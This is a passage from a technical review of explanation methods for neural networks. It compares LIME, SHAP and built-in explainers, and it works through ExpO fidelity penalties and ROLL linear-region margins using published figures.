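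Experiments with known answers also show that stability can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) uses logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, because one can read the correct scores directly from both. LIME appeared to be the least stable of three explainers, yet its scores were the closest to the correct ones. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, ordinary LIME's near-perfect agreement between repeated runs often results from a linear model too rigid to follow the network. The more flexible neural tree was slightly less stable but fitted the network better on most datasets.

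*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues instead that requiring interpretations to be robust should help researchers find the faithful one, because without robustness several incompatible accounts of the same behaviour can coexist. This requirement is sensible where the model is steady, but near x = 0.9 in model B it would reject the correct explanation.

One way to reconcile these positions is to compare an explanation's sensitivity with the model's. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the explanation must have a large error somewhere nearby. By this standard, LIME's changing explanations of nearly identical digits look like a fault. But a model's slope can change a lot between nearby inputs even when its output barely changes, as in x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x), so the test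 needs to fit the kind of score the explanation gives.

How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer debugging a model should see its reliance on noise, even when that reliance is erratic. For someone studying the underlying phenomenon, they argue that the explanation should show the features the model uses consistently, and perhaps be even more stable than the model. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) likewise treats the balance between faithfulness and robustness as a choice that depends on the task.

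Built-in designs have an advantage here because training can change the model along with its explanation. If a penalty makes the model's slopes steadier, steady coefficients are also correct. But the penalty makes the model less accurate where the true outcome jumps, as when a lender refuses everyone below a certain income.

### Comparisons since 2018

*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) compares a built-in explainer directly with LIME and SHAP on medical images. The explainer selects the most informative parts of each input, without giving them coefficients, and the network makes its diagnosis from those parts alone. For example, the explainer selects 30 of the 100 square patches in a CT image of a COVID-19 patient's lungs. LIME and SHAP explain a separate network with the same encoders but no built-in explainer.

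The test keeps only the marked regions and measures the drop in the probability of the predicted class. The paper calls this fidelity, but it is the sufficiency test from the first section. The paper also reports maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation after a small change to the input. Lower is better for all these figures:

| Images and measure | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
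| Lung CT, confidence drop (%) | 36.4 | 48.1 | 30.2 |
| Lung CT, maximum sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Glaucoma, confidence drop (%) | 12.0 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| Glaucoma, maximum sensitivity | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

SMILE has the best result in every row, but the confidence test closely resembles its own training. SMILE learns to diagnose from a few selected patches, whereas the other network normally sees whole images and may do badly when 70 of 100 patches are removed. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, the test is valid for SMILE but doubtful for the other network. SMILE also loses 30.2% of its confidence when it keeps the patches it is supposed to rely on, which is odd. Perhaps the explainer picks different patches when it sees the reduced image.

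Yang and colleagues also trained a version of their network with random masks in place of the explainer, to compare accuracy. Running LIME and SHAP on that version would be a fairer test, because it has learned to handle missing patches. The sensitivity figures are better evidence for SMILE because they don't depend on deleting patches, but they still compare explanations of two different networks.

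SASANet avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because it is trained to make predictions from incomplete sets of features. In *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, masking the five features ranked highest by SASANet's own scores reduced the AUC on the Higgs data from 0.872 to 0.616. Masking KernelSHAP's top five reduced it only to 0.746, so the built-in scores were much better at finding the features whose absence hurt the predictions. This is stronger evidence for a built-in explanation than the SENN test, which set coefficients to zero, but it still favours SASANet because the test and SASANet's training define a missing feature in the same way.

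Some built-in explanations are correct by construction. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains approvals with rules taken from the model itself, so any applicant who satisfies the rule is guaranteed approval. Using these explanations to predict the model's decisions therefore gave no false positives, while using LIME's gave false positive rates of 19.78% on the FICO credit data and 15.71% on the German Credit data.

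However, an explanation can reproduce a prediction without revealing the rule behind it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) studies networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, and mark part of the graph as the explanation. Suppose such a network accepts a graph only if all its nodes are blue. A single blue node gets the same answer, but marking it doesn't show that every node must be blue. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several networks of this type and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

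*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asks language models to decide whether two records describe the same thing and to state which parts of the records mattered. Post hoc explanations were significantly more faithful than these statements. This result doesn't count against SENN, which uses its coefficients to compute its answer. A language model generates its statement after or alongside the answer, and the statement need not play any part in computing it.

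The most useful independent benchmark is *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023). The researchers generated 50 species of cartoon birds from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. They trained every network on some birds with missing parts, so removing a part later doesn't produce an unfamiliar image. They then scored 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods from 0 to 1.

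BagNet, a built-in design that scores small patches of an image separately, scored highest, at 0.90. Two combinations with post hoc methods, one using Grad-CAM, came next at 0.86. B-cos, another built-in design, scored 0.82, just above the 0.81 of the best post hoc method on the most similar network. On the part of the benchmark that checks whether importance scores match the effects of removing each part, RISE, a post hoc method that runs the network on randomly masked images, scored highest, at 0.79. The benchmark did not include SHAP. LIME did well at finding the important parts, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 for completeness, but Hesse and colleagues treated its output as a yes-or-no map and gave it zero on any test that needed the size of a score.

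ProtoPNet, a built-in design based on typical examples, scored far lower, at 0.48. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) later found an error in the published code, which they report in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*. Correcting it raised ProtoPNet's score for matching the effects of removal from 0.24 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation. Its overall score rises to 0.69 by the benchmark's own averaging. Using the network's detailed similarity maps instead of the rectangles drawn around them raises the overall score to 0.74, above Grad-CAM's 0.69 on the same type of network.

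## Can training make an ordinary network easier for LIME to explain?

Explanation-based Optimization (ExpO), a method by Plumb and colleagues, keeps a network's architecture but trains the network to be easier for LIME to fit. It works on any network that standard software can train with gradients. During training, it penalizes the network according to how badly a linear model fits the network's outputs around each training example.

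### The penalty step by step

For each training example, ExpO does the following:

1. It draws m neighbours by adding random noise to the features.
2. It runs the network on each neighbour.
3. It fits a linear model to the m outputs by least squares.
4. It averages the squared gaps between the linear model and the outputs, multiplies the average by a weight γ, and adds the result to the prediction error.

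The linear model stands in for LIME, which would be too slow to run at every training step.

Suppose a network with one feature currently computes x², and the neighbours of x = 2 are 1, 2 and 3. The outputs are 1, 4 and 9. The best-fitting line has a slope of 4 and values of 0.67, 4.67 and 8.67 at these points, so the outputs differ from it by 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. The penalty is the average of the squared differences, 0.22.

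Training also needs the derivative of the penalty. Changing an output changes its own gap and moves the fitted line. The line already minimises the squared error, so a tiny movement of the line leaves the error unchanged, and only the direct effect on the gap counts. The derivative for each output is therefore two-thirds of its gap, which gives 0.22, −0.44 and 0.22. Gradient descent lowers the two outer outputs and raises the middle one. If the outputs could move freely, they would end up exactly on the line, still with a slope of 4, so the penalty removes the bend without flattening the function. In a real network, the prediction error pulls the outputs back towards the training data, and γ sets the balance between the penalty and the prediction error.

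Two neighbours would have been too few here, because a line can pass through any two points, so the penalty would always be zero. With d features and an intercept, ExpO needs at least d + 2 neighbours, or 92 for a dataset with 90 features.

The fit takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations. If m grows in proportion to d, ten times as many features require a thousand times as many operations. The network also has to process every neighbour. In the earlier count for SENN, an ordinary training step took 3 units of computation and a SENN step took 6. Each neighbour adds another 3 to the ordinary step, so a step with 100 neighbours takes 303 units, not counting the fit. A reviewer of Plumb and colleagues' paper objected that the cubic growth in computation rules out inputs with very many features, for which people especially want explanations. The main experiments used up to 102 features, and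 each network trained within a few minutes on a desktop processor.

A faster version, ExpO-1D, picks one feature at random, varies only that feature, and fits a line. The fit takes on the order of m operations, and m can be small. On the dataset with 90 features, this halved the time per training step. However, ExpO-1D can't detect interactions between features. If a rectangle's height stays at 3 and its width is 2 + a, the area is 6 + 3a, which is linear in a. The area is also linear when only the height varies, so its ExpO-1D penalty is zero everywhere. The full penalty, with independent noise of 0.5 in each side and many neighbours, is about 0.06.

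### Why not use the gradient or shrink the weights?

Plumb and colleagues plot a wavy function whose gradients at 0.4 and 0.5 give two very different lines. Each line describes the function only in a tiny region, while a line fitted over the whole interval from 0 to 1 follows the trend. The function x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x) from the section on input changes is an extreme case of this. With noise of 0.5, its ExpO penalty is only about 0.0000005, so the penalty hardly affects the ripple, which LIME would average out anyway.

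A developer can also choose how far from each point the plane should match the network. In the main experiments, features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 for training but only 0.1 for measuring fidelity. Training with the wider noise generally gave the lowest LIME errors on housing data, even when they were measured in the smaller neighbourhood.

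Developers already use penalties on a network's weights to prevent overfitting. The L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and the L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Both shrink the weights that produce slope as well as those that produce curvature, but only curvature makes a network hard for LIME to explain. The function 100x, for example, is steep but linear. On the housing data, LIME's average squared error was 0.140 without a penalty, 0.12 with L2, 0.13 with L1 and 0.057 with ExpO. On red wine ratings, L2 raised the error from 0.033 to 0.047. The exception was the "day" dataset, where the true relationship is almost exactly linear and both weight penalties reduced the error about seven- or eightfold.

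### Fidelity and accuracy on eight datasets

The main experiments cover seven regression datasets, with 20 trials each. The outcomes also have a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 1 equals the variance of the outcome. LIME error is the average squared gap between LIME's plane and the network on test data, and prediction error is the average squared gap between the network and the true outcome:

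| Dataset (features) | LIME error, ordinary | LIME error, ExpO | LIME error, ExpO-1D | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use (7) | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Communities (102) | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Day (14) | 0.0012 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| Housing (11) | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
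| Music (69) | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Red wine (11) | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Song release years (90) | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.583 | 0.557 |

For the ordinary housing network, LIME's linear approximation differed from the network's predictions by as much as those predictions differed from the real prices. Training with ExpO cut LIME's approximation error by 59% and left the network's accuracy about the same.

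Plumb and colleagues report that fidelity improved by at least 25%. This is true of every row of the table, where the smallest gain is 28%. The 25% figure is slightly too high for MAPLE, another post hoc explainer, which uses a set of decision trees to learn its neighbourhoods from the data. MAPLE's errors on the communities and music data fell by only 22% or 23%.

The eighth dataset, SUPPORT2, holds records of 9,104 patients, and the network predicts who will die in hospital. Accuracy was 83.0% for the ordinary network, 83.4% with ExpO and 82.0% with ExpO-1D. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. ExpO reduced LIME's error on the network's score for one of the two outcomes from 0.182 to 0.051.

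Another reviewer of Plumb and colleagues' paper found these gains unconvincing because ExpO optimises the same measure that the experiments report. The objection is fair for LIME's fidelity, although the test examples were not used in training. The MAPLE results are more independent, since MAPLE chooses different neighbourhoods. LIME's coefficients also became more stable, which the fidelity penalty doesn't directly require. On the housing data, the average squared distance between explanations of neighbouring examples fell from 0.0047 to 0.0012.

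An early version of Plumb and colleagues' paper also offers a proof that good fidelity on training examples carries over to new ones. Under its bound, if no neighbourhood error can exceed C, 1,000 examples give 95% confidence that the true average error is at most 0.04 · C above the measured one. But the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the network to be fixed before anyone draws the examples. Training fits the network to those examples, so the proof fails for them. The bound does hold for a separate test set, so the test results are better evidence.

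ExpO changes the network itself rather than improving the description of the original one. For one house, LIME's error fell from 1.15 to 0.02 with ExpO-1D, and four of the eleven coefficients became zero after rounding. The coefficient for the share of lower-status residents went from −0.3 to −0.5. A bank that retrained its credit model this way would get clearer explanations of the new model's decisions, but not of those the old model had already made.

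The wine network seems to have become almost linear. Across the five wines that Plumb and colleagues list, no LIME coefficient varies by more than 0.02. In the ordinary network, the coefficient for sulphates ranges from 0.13 to 0.38. Since the prediction error hardly changed, a linear regression might have done about as well on this dataset. This fits a conjecture by Günther and colleagues that a model has useful local post hoc explanations for every input only if it is already simple.

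### The comparison with SENN

Plumb and colleagues trained SENN and ExpO networks on the UCI breast cancer data and ran LIME and MAPLE on both. The errors are average squared gaps in predicted probability:

| Network | Accuracy | MAPLE error | LIME error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, tuned for accuracy | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.10 |
| ExpO, stronger penalty | 0.92 | 0.0014 | 0.0035 |
| SENN | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

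The tuned network is more accurate than SENN, and the strongly penalised one is as accurate as SENN but easier for LIME and MAPLE to explain. However, the tuned network's explanations are less accurate than Plumb and colleagues suggest. They treat its MAPLE error of 0.039 as an error of around 4% and consider it probably acceptable, but 0.039 is a squared error. Its square root is 0.20, so MAPLE typically missed the network's predicted probability by about 20 percentage points, and LIME missed it by about 32.

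A reviewer also objected that nobody should run LIME on a SENN, which supplies its own coefficients. When Plumb and colleagues used those coefficients, the error was 0.000031, less than a hundredth of LIME's error on the equally accurate ExpO network. But SENN's coefficients were less stable, with an average squared change of 0.0021, compared with 0.000024 for LIME's on the ExpO network. Each method was better on one measure by a factor of about 100, although Plumb and colleagues call the results generally comparable.

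The main remaining argument for ExpO here is accuracy. SENN's 0.92 has a standard error of 0.033, so the gap is about two standard errors. SENN may also have been poorly tuned. The early version of Plumb and colleagues' paper reports roughly 97% accuracy for SENN on MNIST digits, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured 98.7% even with their largest penalty.

For images, where a change in one pixel means little, ExpO has a version that penalises any change in the output across the neighbourhood. On MNIST it kept accuracy at 99% and reduced the average squared change in the gradient from 6.94 to 0.0008. But this penalty favours flat functions over linear ones. A network with gradients 93 times smaller would show the same reduction, even if its gradients varied just as much relative to their size.

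### Sixty people try to raise a house price

Plumb and colleagues tested whether better fidelity helps people change a prediction, using 60 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant had to move the predicted price of a house into a target range by changing one feature at a time by a fixed amount. LIME supplied a new explanation after every change. Participants saw an ordinary network and an ExpO network side by side, both starting from the same house, with their positions randomised between participants. The screen hid the features' names, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge of house prices, and showed only the size of each feature's expected effect.

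Everyone completed five rounds with both networks. A few rounds took hundreds of steps, probably because of random clicking, and the researchers removed anyone with a round in the longest 1%. This left 54 people. They needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one (p = 0.001). They also said which explanations they preferred:

| Question | ExpO | Ordinary | No preference |
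|---|---|---|---|
| More useful for the task | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Closer to what they expected | 26 | 11 | 17 |

The reported p-values, 0.012 and 0.042, come from testing whether all three answers were equally common. Comparing only the two networks gives similar results. If participants with a preference had chosen at random, splits at least as uneven as 28 to 11 and 26 to 11 would occur about 1% and 2% of the time. One participant wrote that the ExpO network "seemed to do what I expected more often". Most participants who preferred the ordinary network cared about reaching the target quickly, and its unpredictable jumps may sometimes have taken them there by luck.

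A simple program that picked features using only LIME's numbers also did better with the ExpO network, which makes it less likely that people did better merely because of practice. But the two conditions used different networks, so some of the difference could come from the ExpO network being easier to steer, regardless of LIME's explanations.

The task also suits ExpO, because success depends on predicting the effect of one modest change. The study used one dataset, and real applicants can't change every feature equally easily. Reviewers regretted that the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance and had compared ExpO only with ordinary training. A SENN would have been an obvious third condition. Unlike error figures alone, though, the study provides direct evidence that higher fidelity helps people perform a task.

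### Would ExpO help SHAP?

Plumb and colleagues tested LIME and MAPLE but not SHAP. In a footnote to the early version, they explain that SHAP requires linear models of on/off components, which was too limiting for their purpose.

There is little reason to expect ExpO to improve SHAP's explanations much. ExpO's penalty depends on how the network behaves near its training examples, while SHAP replaces features with baseline values that may be far away. Suppose the training examples lie near x = 0 and x = 10. The network computes x below 2 and 20 − x above 8, and a straight line joins the two pieces. If ExpO samples neighbourhoods with noise of 0.5, almost every neighbourhood lies within one straight piece, so the penalty is practically zero. At x = 10, LIME returns the correct slope of −1. SHAP with a baseline of 0 returns an attribution of 10, and a user who raised x because of it would lower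 the output.

ExpO doesn't necessarily make SHAP values more stable either. Under the bound in the previous section, SHAP values can change faster when the network is steeper, and ExpO doesn't penalise steepness. SHAP should benefit when the penalty makes a network nearly linear everywhere, as apparently happened with the wine data, because users can recover a linear model's coefficients from SHAP values if the features are independent.

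There is little evidence on SHAP and regularised networks. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) gives fidelity scores for networks with and without regularisation. For the top three features, SHAP's score rose from 0.839 to 0.947 with regularisation, while LIME's fell from 0.984 to 0.977. These scores are hard to interpret because LIME and SHAP score almost the same with all 82 features ablated, so the measure may reflect how little predictions change when features are removed. In that case, a higher score could mean that SHAP's top features mattered less.

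A developer can also penalise SHAP values directly. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) adds one penalty for spreading contributions over many features and another for differences in contributions between examples. The experiments used LightGBM, a decision-tree method, rather than neural networks. On five classification datasets, the top features' share of the contributions rose from 0.855 to 0.891, and accuracy improved slightly. Stability, which the second penalty was meant to improve, fell from 0.865 to 0.860. That penalty also compares every pair of examples, however different, so it penalises even the differences that SHAP values should show in a linear model.

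### Decision trees and forbidden features

ExpO makes a network easier to imitate with a linear model. Wu and colleagues (2018) instead penalised networks that a small decision tree can't imitate, and in 2019 they extended this to separate trees for different regions of the input. Plumb and colleagues disagree with a reviewer who expected LIME to explain these networks well too. They point out that LIME explains even small decision trees badly. For example, a tree that outputs 0 below an income threshold and 1 above it is easy to read, but no straight line fits it well near the threshold.

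Other penalties control which features the network uses. In Right for the Right Reasons (Ross and colleagues, 2017), a user marks features that shouldn't matter for certain examples, and training penalises the gradient with respect to those features. For example, a hospital could mark the corner of an X-ray that contains the hospital's label. ExpO doesn't need a user to mark features, but it can't prevent the network from relying on the label and would only make that reliance easier for LIME to describe.

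*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) evaluates the plausibility and fairness of Integrated Gradients and SHAP explanations for text classifiers. It first discards negative scores because they count against the predicted class. This is reasonable for finding words that support a prediction, but the remaining scores no longer add up to the output. An explanation can also look plausible to people without predicting how the network responds to a change.

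### A neighbourhood penalty for built-in coefficients

ExpO's fit is unnecessary if the network supplies its own coefficients. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that computes coefficients and an offset for each input, like the SENN with an offset described earlier. Its penalty takes the coefficients at one example, uses them to predict the network's outputs at nearby points, and averages the squared errors. The penalty has no d³ term and needs no minimum number of neighbours, and training doesn't have to differentiate a gradient.

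Hammer and colleagues tested the new penalty on data from the formula 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise. At one test point the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90. Without it, the network's coefficients were both within 0.01 of zero, because an L1 penalty on the coefficients had pushed almost all of the prediction into the offset. With the new penalty, the coefficients were 0.66 and 0.91. Both networks predicted almost equally well, with squared errors of 0.0115 and 0.0118.

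On a benchmark with step-like data, the average squared error of the slopes was 0.13 for the penalised network's coefficients, 3.20 for LIME and 4.38 for SHAP. LIME and SHAP were applied to a separate network without the penalty, and SHAP isn't designed to measure slopes. SHAP did better on a faithfulness measure based on ranking, with 0.86 against 0.72.

Across seven real datasets, the penalty raised the average AUC from 0.808 to 0.818. CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, reached 0.829. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that needs no explainer, reached 0.820, so the penalised network did no better than it on average.

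The choice of neighbours may also limit what an applicant can learn from the coefficients. Hammer and colleagues place each artificial neighbour at a random point on the line between the example and a nearby example of the same class. This keeps neighbours close to real data. But a refused applicant wants to know what would lead to approval, and the penalty tests the coefficients only in the direction of other refused applicants.

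## Over how large a region is a network linear, and can training enlarge it?

ExpO and the penalty of Hammer and colleagues test a network's coefficients at a sample of nearby points. For a network built from ReLU units, a developer can instead calculate exactly how far from an input the coefficients remain valid.

Each ReLU unit, or neuron, is on if the weighted sum z of its inputs is positive and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a single linear function with fixed coefficients and a fixed offset. A linear region is a set of inputs for which the same neurons are on. Inside it, the gradient has perfect fidelity, meaning zero squared error, but the coefficients usually change beyond its edge.

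A user therefore needs to know where each linear region ends. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradients are informative about a piecewise linear function if the user knows the boundaries of its pieces in advance.

### The distance to the edge

Suppose a network has a single neuron and outputs z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the input (3, 1), z is 8. The gradient of z is (3, 4), which has length 5, so z falls by at most 5 per unit of distance. The boundary where z reaches zero is therefore 8/5 = 1.6 away, at its nearest point (2.04, −0.28). The coefficients (3, 4) are exact up to that boundary. At (2, −1), which is past it, the linear formula gives −3 but the network outputs 0.

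With many neurons, the nearest edge counts:

margin(x) = minimum over all neurons of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖

Suppose a second neuron computes x₁ − 2x₂. At (3, 1) this equals 1 and its gradient has length 2.24, so its edge is 0.45 away and the margin falls from 1.6 to 0.45. In a deep network, a later neuron's z is a linear function of the features only until an earlier neuron switches. The formula still gives the right minimum, because no neuron switches closer than that. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derived the formula in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019), at about the same time as Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2019).

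Croce and colleagues also cover other ways of measuring a change. If only one feature may change, we divide by the largest slope, which gives 8/4 = 2 for the first neuron. If all features may change at once by the same amount, we divide by the sum of the slopes' absolute values, which gives 8/7 ≈ 1.14.

Linear regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. To check whether its coefficients hold for an applicant whose income rises by $5,000, a bank only has to run the network on the changed application and see whether the same neurons are on as before. If none has switched, the coefficients are exact for that rise and for every smaller one. If several changed applications pass this check, the coefficients are also exact for any weighted average of them.

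The margin can underestimate how far an explanation applies, because the explanation can stay nearly correct well past the region's edge. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of trained networks by Gamba and colleagues (2022), in which many regions had linear functions similar to those of nearby regions.

### Turning the margin into a loss

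Lee and colleagues use the margin to train networks with larger linear regions, a method they call ROLL (robust local linearity). The obvious loss rewards the margin directly:

total loss = prediction error − λ · margin

The margin is hard to optimise. Only the nearest neuron affects it, so each training example provides information about just one neuron, and a different neuron may be nearest after the next step. The margin also has the gradient's length in its denominator, so the reward can grow without limit as that length approaches zero.

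The way round this is to rescale the neurons. Dividing the first neuron's weights and offset by 8, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 8, changes neither the network's output nor the position of the edge. At (3, 1), z drops from 8 to 1 and the gradient's length from 5 to 0.625, but their ratio is still 1.6. Provided no z is exactly zero at a training example, one can therefore require every |z| to be at least 1 without excluding any useful network. A shorter gradient then guarantees a more distant edge. ROLL replaces the strict requirement with a charge for breaking it:

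penalty for one neuron = ‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|)

For the rescaled neuron, the penalty is 1/1.6², or 0.39. Doubling the distance to the edge would cut it to 0.10. If C is too small, though, the network can reduce the penalty without moving the edge. With C = 0.25, halving the neuron's weights and offset again would lower the penalty from 0.39 to 0.22 but leave the edge 1.6 away.

The formula resembles the loss of a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples. ROLL needs no labels, though, because a neuron may be either on or off as long as z is not close to zero.

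Penalising only the worst neuron would still give the training algorithm too little information in a large network. The final loss therefore averages the penalty over a chosen share of the neurons, starting with the worst. The best networks for MNIST used all 1,200 neurons, so the worst one had very little weight. Lee and colleagues suggest that this helps because gradient lengths in different layers are highly correlated, so shortening some tends to shorten the others.

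The penalty needs the gradient of every neuron, and ordinary backpropagation would calculate them one neuron at a time. Lee and colleagues instead freeze each neuron as on or off, which makes the network linear. They run this network on an input of all zeros and on an input with a 1 for one feature and zeros elsewhere. The difference between the two runs is the slope of every neuron with respect to that feature. For the first neuron and x₁, it is (3 − 5) − (−5) = 3. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 785 parallel runs give all the gradients. A faster version tests a few random features and scales up the result, which on average equals the full sum of squared slopes.

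### How far the edges moved

Lee and colleagues trained their MNIST networks on rescaled pixel values but converted the margins back to a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. One grey level is 1/255 on this scale. The table gives medians over the 10,000 test images, and the last column counts the distinct regions that contain those images:

| Network | Accuracy | Margin | Safe change to any one pixel (grey levels) | Regions |
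|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 1.4 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 13.5 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 40.6 | 8,523 |

ROLL made the median margin about 15 times larger at the same accuracy, and about 50 times larger with a one-percentage-point loss of accuracy. The increases in the paper's summary, 10 and 30 times, match the single-pixel figures better.

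The regions are still small after ROLL training. Changing all 784 pixels by one grey level moves an image by 28/255 = 0.11, almost four times the largest median margin in the table. Noise too faint to see can therefore take a typical image out of its region.

In the ordinary network, every test image was in its own region. With the stronger penalty, some regions contained several images, including similar-looking digits such as a 1 and a 7. The network has the same coefficients for all images in a region, so their scores differ only because their pixels differ.

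An ordinary training step took 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 3.0 for the faster version of the ROLL loss and 26.7 for the exact version. Lee and colleagues describe their approach as only about twice as slow as ordinary training, but the margins in the table come from the exact version, which is about 21 times as slow. They say the faster version gives comparable margins but don't report the figures.

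For a recurrent network trained to identify speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels, ROLL made the median margin 3.4 times larger at equal accuracy. This is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the settings using the test data.

The gains were much smaller on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Each image had 268,203 pixel values, too many for calculating margins, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed when every value could move by up to about 8 grey levels. They added up the absolute changes in all the slopes and averaged this total over 8,000 randomly altered copies of each image. The median across images fell by only about 6%, from 777.4 to 732.0. Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.7% for the ordinary network and 80.8% for ROLL. As with ExpO's gradients on MNIST, smaller slopes alone could account for the improvement. ROLL did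 more for the worst image, where the average total change fell by 28%.

### Stable coefficients and stable predictions

Having stable coefficients is different from resisting adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes the network predict a different class. The function 100x has a stable coefficient, but a tiny step in x can change its output a lot. A tiny step barely changes the output of x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x), but can change its coefficient a lot. In the Caltech-256 test, Lee and colleagues searched for the altered copies that distorted the gradient most. Of 1,024 copies, only 42 changed the ordinary network's prediction, and 40 changed the ROLL network's.

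Large regions can nevertheless help prove that small changes to the input won't reverse a prediction. Suppose the one-neuron network approves an applicant when its output exceeds 3. From (3, 1), the decision boundary is (8 − 3)/5 = 1 away, and the region's edge is 1.6 away. The network is linear all the way to the boundary, so the smallest change that reverses the decision is exactly 1. If the edge were closer than the boundary, no change smaller than the distance to the edge could reverse the decision.

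Croce and colleagues therefore penalise training examples that lie too close to either a region's edge or a decision boundary. With this penalty, a convolutional network's error on MNIST rose from 0.91% to 1.65%, but the researchers could prove that 94% of the tested images would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 0.1. They could prove this for none of the images with the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the error rose more, from 24.6% to 34.6%.

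Larger regions did not always make a network harder to attack. On MNIST, Croce and colleagues compared a network penalised only for closeness to the decision boundary with one also penalised for closeness to region edges. The added penalty raised the average distance they could prove safe from 0.35 to 0.69, but a strong attack needed an average change of 1.69 in both cases.

Their results on traffic signs matter more for explanations. After their training, the nearest decision boundary of a network with one hidden layer lay inside the image's linear region for 99.97% of test images, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. Test error also fell, from 12.27% to 11.15%. When the boundary lies inside the region, the network's coefficients are exact up to the nearest point where the decision changes, as a refused applicant would want from an explanation. However, the boundary lay inside the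 region for only 0.20% of images with the same kind of network on MNIST, and for none with the convolutional network on traffic signs.

Training for robustness can also improve gradients without aiming to enlarge the linear regions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes image classifiers whose output cannot change by more than the input does. Their gradients point towards realistic examples of another class, so following the gradient can turn a handwritten 0 into a 5.

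### Where ordinary training puts the edges

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) found that the distance to the nearest edge of a linear region stayed roughly constant while a network learned MNIST. Training for much longer may give a different result. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) cites work by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the data dropped sharply very late in training, as the network became more robust. Patel and Montúfar saw a similar drop in a network that started with unusually large weights and was trained on 1,000 MNIST images.

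Patel and Montúfar also prove that the density of edges near the data is at most a constant times the sum of the neurons' average gradient lengths. ROLL penalises the squares of those lengths, so the theorem supports averaging over all neurons. The theoretical link between density and robustness is weaker, because that bound also depends on how strongly later layers amplify a change.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) found that an L1 penalty on the weights reduced the number of linear regions, while dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, increased it.

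The total number of regions is a poor guide to where their edges lie. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, drew straight lines between patients in a breast cancer dataset and counted the edges each line crossed, where a neuron switches on or off. Training reduced the count by 24.1% between two malignant cases and by 22.5% between two benign ones, but raised it by 18.6% between a malignant and a benign case, from about 71 to roughly 84. One list of coefficients therefore can't describe the whole path from one diagnosis to the other. The same problem could affect a refused applicant who wants to know how to get approved.

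To get more edges near the data, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, penalise large values of |z|, whereas ROLL penalises small ones. They fade the penalty out as training proceeds. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their networks learned faster at first and ended with comparable or slightly better accuracy. If having many edges near the data helps networks learn, that may be one reason strong ROLL penalties reduce accuracy.

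A developer can also remove regions after training. Plate and colleagues delete neurons that are almost always off, merge neurons that switch at similar inputs, and make neurons permanently linear if they are almost always on. They did this to speed up the search for a network's best input. On a problem in chemical plant design, it cut computing time by 40% to 50% and kept the solutions within 1% of the reference. However, the simplified network is a different model, so its coefficients don't exactly explain the original's decisions.

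### Networks without linear regions

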